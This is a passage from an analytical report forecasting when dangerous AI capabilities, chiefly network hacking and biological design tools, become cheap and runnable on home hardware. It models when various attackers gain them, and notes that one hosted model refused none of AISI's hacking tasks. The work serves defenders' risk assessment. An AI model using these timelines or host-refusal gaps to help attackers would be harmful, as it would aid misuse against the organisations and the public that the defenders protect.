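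The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists eight of the 13 tools in the red group (61.5%) as fully open source. It also cites a separate study in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Availability is part of the score, so an open tool is likely to rank above an otherwise identical private one. The 61.5% therefore does not show that open tools have more dangerous abilities than closed ones. A fairer comparison would use the ability scores alone and include the other 44 tools.

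Outsiders cannot easily make that comparison because the index does not name its 57 tools. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) interprets the omission as a deliberate precaution. It also reports that protein engineering had the most tools in need of immediate action. Withholding the names avoids giving attackers a list of tools to seek out, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the scores or working out when a particular tool became usable.

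The index scores how available a tool is without specifying to whom. A free protein-design program may be easy for a computational biologist to use but useless to a beginner who does not know which protein to design. Hardware is probably a smaller obstacle than it is for Kimi K3, since Zakaria notes that people can develop many of these tools with modest computing power. Most people will likely take longer to acquire the know-how than the hardware.

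*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes another scheme that combines ability and accessibility. It adds the seriousness of the possible harm, and a tool's risk level changes with its context. The scheme places AI agents that carry out laboratory work in the high tier because of how much they do without supervision, however sophisticated any single result is.

Agents could also change the index's scores for tools that stay the same. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Richard Moulange, another of the index's researchers, expects people to put biology questions to AI agents, which would run specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. A Basic actor could then use tools that now require training in computational biology. RAND calls existing assessments "mostly static" and is building a version that it will update continuously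 as new tools appear.

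## Forecasts of when today's best models will run at home

Once a reviewer has settled on an attacker's budget and skills, as Zhang proposes, the next step is to estimate when that attacker will be able to use a capability. Two trends help with this estimate. Getting a result of a given quality from a hosted model costs less every year, and the smallest model that can produce that result keeps shrinking, so more home computers can run it. Forecasters have used both trends to predict dates, one of which has already passed.

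### The falling price of a fixed score

Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% every three months, or to roughly one-thirteenth each year (0.53⁴ ≈ 8%).

Costs on individual tasks can fall much faster or slower than this average. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts the fall at 725-fold, whereas a steady 13-fold yearly fall would have given about 47-fold over 18 months. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems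 and 7- to 10-fold on games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test and a 3.2-fold fall on another.

Some of this variation depends on how long ago models first reached a given score. The cost of achieving the score initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. Forecasters who extrapolate the rate from the first few months over several years will therefore expect cheap access much too early.

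If the yearly fall stays constant, a short formula gives the wait:

years to reach a budget = ln(cost now ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the yearly fall is how many times cheaper the task gets in a year. Take the $85 that one long run of Claude Opus 4.6 cost in AISI's hacking tests, and a budget of $1:

ln(85) ÷ ln(13) = 4.44 ÷ 2.56 ≈ 1.73 years, or about 21 months

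Prices fall more slowly as a capability ages, which changes this answer. If the yearly price drop slows from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, the price of a newly reached capability takes about 16 months to fall from $85 to $1. For a capability that is already two years old, the same fall takes about 34 months, even if the decline slows no further.

The $85 is also the cost of a single attempt, which may fail. One commenter under Roodman and Bye's article argued that the cost of finished work includes retries, the software around the model and a person to check the output, and expected it to fall much more slowly than the cost of a test score. Retries are easy to include in the forecast. If one run in ten succeeds, each success costs $850 on average, and the wait for a $1 success grows from 21 months to 32. Any tenfold error in the starting cost would likewise move the date by only 11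 months.

### Slower and faster rates

An error in the assumed yearly fall in cost can distort a forecast much more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates a cautious rate from improvements in hardware and algorithms. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms cut the computation needed about threefold. Together they make a fixed task at least four times cheaper each year, without counting price competition. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. *The Price of Progress* found that actual prices for a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

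Prices sometimes fall much faster. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* reports that the price of one level of ability fell from $1.22 per task in February 2026 to $0.022 in August, and estimates that a 100-fold drop takes about a year. In August, the company, which makes software for neuroscientists, checked about ten thousand scientific papers for reused data for a little over $100. The same work at the same quality would have cost several thousand dollars in March.

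*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate. Zhu combined 21,024 advertised prices with thousands of test scores and found that the price per token, for models of equal ability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The figure ranged from 29% to 59%, depending on how Zhu handled errors in the scores. Zhu could not establish from the data that the price per completed task fell at all.

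| Estimate | Yearly fall | Wait from $85 to $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 1.7-fold | 8.7 years |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 4-fold | 38 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, low end | 5-fold | 33 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, high end | 10-fold | 23 months |
| Emberson and Roodman | 13-fold | 21 months |
| CatalystNeuro | 100-fold | 12 months |

The top and bottom rows differ partly because Zhu's index covers models of every quality, while Emberson and Roodman follow only the cheapest model that reaches each score. Buyers get the faster fall only by switching whenever a cheaper model catches up, since the advertised prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. Zhu acknowledges that the per-task data cover just 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's price frontier, too few to test their result. Criminals have a strong reason to switch, so the 13-fold rate is probably the better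 guide to misuse.

In AISI's own tests of a hacking task, the price fell more slowly. GLM-5.2 did as well on the simulated company network as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, at $46 a run instead of $85. At that rate, just under threefold a year, the $1 run would be more than four years away. This is only one pair of models, though, and AISI did not search for the cheapest model that could match Opus 4.5.

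Prices also fall in steps. Zhu found that half of the total decline happened in two months, February and September 2025, because cheap new models came out then. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. The formula can give a reasonable estimate of the year a capability will become affordable, but hardly the month.

Another commenter under Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the price decline came from investors letting AI companies sell at a loss. If those subsidies end, some prices could rise again. Hosted prices are also a poor guide to when a model will run at home, because a home computer can run a model only if it has enough memory.

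### Shrinking a capability until it fits

Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicts that by late 2027 one RTX 5090 will run a new, smaller model that is as good as GLM-5.2. Osman, who founded a company that helps people run AI on their own hardware, does not expect GLM-5.2 itself to fit on the card.

It relies on a pattern called the densing law, which researchers found in 51 open models tested on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halved about every 3.5 months. That gives a formula for home use:

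months until it fits = 3.5 × log₂(parameters now ÷ parameters that fit)

The logarithm, log₂, gives the number of halvings the model needs. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and Epoch calculates that an RTX 5090 can hold about 42 billion. GLM-5.2 is therefore 17.7 times too large and needs 4.1 halvings, which take 14.5 months from its release in June 2026, until about September 2027. If the model needs memory for long answers, only 25 billion parameters fit and the wait is 17 months, until about November 2027. Both dates are close to Osman's forecast.

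The densing law may not hold for the work people most want done. All 51 models were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, and none of the five tests involved long jobs with many steps. Osman also cites a case of much faster progress. Qwen 3.6 27B came out two to three months after Qwen 3.5 397B and beat it with about a fifteenth as many parameters, though the gains were largest in coding and the bigger model still scores higher on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. The law predicts that a reduction of that size would take nearly 14 months.

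The same formula can estimate when a model as capable as Claude Mythos 5 will run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably in AISI's hacking tests and has 2.8 trillion parameters, 67 times as many as an RTX 5090 can fit. If the law holds, the number of parameters needed for the same capability halves every 3.5 months. The six halvings needed to run on the card would then take 21 months from November 2026, until August 2028. An ordinary laptop that can spare 8 GiB for weights has room for about 16 billion parameters, so it would follow five months later, in January 2029.

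In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder uses another method to forecast when a model as good as Claude Fable 5 will run on a basic MacBook Air, and reaches a similar date. The forecast extends trends in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for frontier models, open models and laptop-sized open models, and assumes that open models are about four months behind the frontier. It covers only test scores, and Pateder expects equal performance on real work to take another 6 to 12 months. The forecast is cautious in assuming that $1,000 will never buy a better laptop than it does today.

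A projection on the r/LocalLLaMA forum estimates that today's best models will run at home in July 2028. It assumes a wait of 25 months, the average of very few past cases. Two past waits suggest that this figure is reasonable but unreliable. GPT-3's abilities took nearly three years to reach a laptop and GPT-4's took almost 21 months. Their average is about 27 months, but using either wait alone instead would move the date by at least half a year. Waits may also be getting shorter, in which case the projected date is too late.

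In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), Epoch AI forecast a much earlier date, based on its graphics-card study. It expected any frontier capability to become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both from June 2026, that means by June 2027.

| Forecast | Capability | Machine | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
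| Epoch AI | Any frontier model | One gaming card | Within a year of release | The lag of 2023–2025 continues |
| Osman | GLM-5.2 | One RTX 5090 | Late 2027 | Parameters needed halve every 3.5 months |
| r/LocalLLaMA projection | The best models of mid-2026 | Home computer | July 2028 | The wait equals the past average |
| Densing law applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5's hacking | One RTX 5090 | August 2028 | As for Osman |
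| Pateder | Claude Fable 5 | Ordinary laptop | By 2029 | Index trends continue |

Three of the dates fall within about a year of one another, but that is weak confirmation, because all three assume that small models will keep improving at roughly their past rate. Epoch AI's date is more than a year earlier than the densing-law estimate for the same card. The date calculated from K3.1 Pro may be too late, because a developer aiming to match Mythos 5 might already have been able to do so with a much smaller model. Epoch AI's date may be too early, because its rule comes from exam-style tests and user votes, on which small models do better than on long attacks. Mid-2027 seems more likely for exam scores, and 2028 for hacking that requires dozens of steps.

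### A forecast that came due on 3 December 2026

On 22 June 2026, Dborin of the AI company Doubleword plotted how many months open models of any size trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026). The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the straight line Dborin drew through it reached zero on 3 December 2026.

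That did not happen. On that day the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was still 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2 in Raschka's comparison. This is not an exact test of the forecast, because Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index to avoid the changes in the Intelligence Index's tests between versions. But the different index is very unlikely to explain the whole three-month gap.

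Dborin had already given a reason to doubt the date. The same analysis on 18 measures produced an average gap of just under five months, which had hardly changed over the whole period. The gap on the coding index had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while the gap on most of the other measures had grown moderately. The actual gap turned out to be three months, so the flat average was wrong by about two months and the falling coding trend by three.

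The failure also shows why a straight line suits this measure poorly. The gap drops suddenly with each strong open release and grows in between. A line that reaches zero on 3 December falls below zero the next day, which would mean open models had taken the lead, though nothing in the earlier data showed that they could.

In April 2026, Citizen Hacker's *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* gave an 85% chance of full parity with Claude Mythos Preview before the end of the year, now a few weeks away. Its main evidence is that the time open models took to match each new closed-model score on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, fell from 440 days to 106. The projection uses only five or six data points, and Dborin's results suggest that coding was the wrong subject to generalise from, because open models had caught up fastest there.

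Whether the forecast succeeds depends on what "generally available" means. Citizen Hacker counts any model the public can use, including closed models whose owners log requests and apply safeguards. GPT-5.5 counts by that definition, and it already matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests in the spring. If only open models count, K3.1 Pro's results in AISI's tests suggest the forecast was about right for hacking. The forecast also required models, open or closed, to reach set scores in science and software engineering, which AISI did not test.

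In December 2025, Osman predicted that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would run on one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, and says this had happened by March. Osman named no test, so nobody else can check the claim. A forecast can be checked only if it specifies the model, machine, test and score.

### One misuse forecast, made twice

Consider the ability that K3.1 Pro showed in AISI's tests, which was to break through the simulated network of a small company. Defenders learned that AI could do this at the latest in June 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Suppose that three kinds of actor want to use the ability privately, on machines that no host can watch. The numbers of actors are invented:

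- 100 organised groups that can rent data-centre chips
- 1,000 skilled individuals, each with one RTX 5090
- 10,000 beginners, each with an ordinary laptop

A forecaster who starts from the release date treats all 11,100 as capable on 4 November 2026, which leaves defenders about five months to prepare for them all.

A forecaster who starts from the usability date has to add each actor's waits. The groups need perhaps a month to set up rented servers. The skilled individuals wait until August 2028 for a small enough model, by the densing-law estimate, and then take three months to adapt it. The beginners wait until January 2029 and then need nine more months, the middle of Pateder's allowance for real work, because they cannot make up for a model's weaknesses themselves.

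The last column of the next table estimates how many defenders are ready in time. It uses the exponential distribution and Commey's illustrative figure of two years for the average defender to install protection:

share ready = 1 − e^(−window ÷ 24 months)

| Actor | Usability date | Window from release date | Window from usability date | Defenders ready by the usability date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
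| Organised groups | December 2026 | 5 months | 6 months | 22% |
| Skilled individuals | November 2028 | 5 months | 29 months | 70% |
| Beginners | October 2029 | 5 months | 40 months | 81% |

The release-date forecast has only 19% of defenders ready when all 11,100 actors become capable. The usability-date forecast has 100 actors capable at the end of 2027, 1,100 at the end of 2028 and all 11,100 at the end of 2029. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* also distinguishes a powerful model's release from its usability. Far fewer people can get the hardware to run such a model than can download it, and the best attackers benefit first.

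The choice of date matters least for the best attackers, the organised groups, because they are ready only a month after the release. Defenders therefore gain almost no time against them. If each group does as much damage as a hundred beginners, the 100 groups do as much as all 10,000 beginners, and about half of the expected harm arrives almost as early as it would if attackers were ready on the release date.

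The rest of the forecast depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong. The next table varies these assumptions one at a time. Its fourth row uses Epoch AI's rule for the gaming card and adds the same five months for the laptop.

| Changed assumption | Skilled individuals | Beginners | Capable actors at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | November 2028 | October 2029 | 100 |
| Adaptation and learning take twice as long | February 2029 | July 2030 | 100 |
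| Parameters needed halve every 7 months | August 2030 | December 2031 | 100 |
| Home models match the frontier within a year | September 2027 | August 2028 | 1,100 |
| Actors are willing to use a host, and hosts let them | January 2027 | July 2027 | 11,100 |

The assumption about hosts matters most. It moves the dates about as far as halving the rate at which models shrink, but in the opposite direction, and it alone makes every actor capable by the end of 2027. Actors who use hosted models don't have to wait for hardware, so they need only the time to learn and adapt. Counting from June 2026, defenders then have about seven months to prepare for the skilled individuals and 13 for the beginners.

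For hacking, the evidence supports using the hosted dates, because Moonshot's own service refused none of AISI's tasks and successful attacks were cheap. Account closures and payment records will deter some people, but an attacker needs only one careless host. For a request that every host would refuse or report, the private dates are the better estimate.

The forecast also assumes that every beginner eventually learns enough. If only one in ten does, the number of capable actors at the end of 2029 falls from 11,100 to 2,100. Improvements in hardware or price would not change that, and for hands-on tasks the Active Site trial suggests that even one in ten may be too high.

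The time defenders have may help them less than its length suggests. According to Uren, the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in attacks. A company that spends 29 months fixing known flaws is still exposed to a new one discovered in month 30.

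In October, Stewart (2026) cited Epoch AI data in *The Epoch Brief* showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since Claude Fable 5 came out. This is early evidence against forecasts that harm will jump as soon as a closed model reaches a new level. It is much weaker evidence about open models, because Fable 5 has safeguards against hacking requests and Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro.
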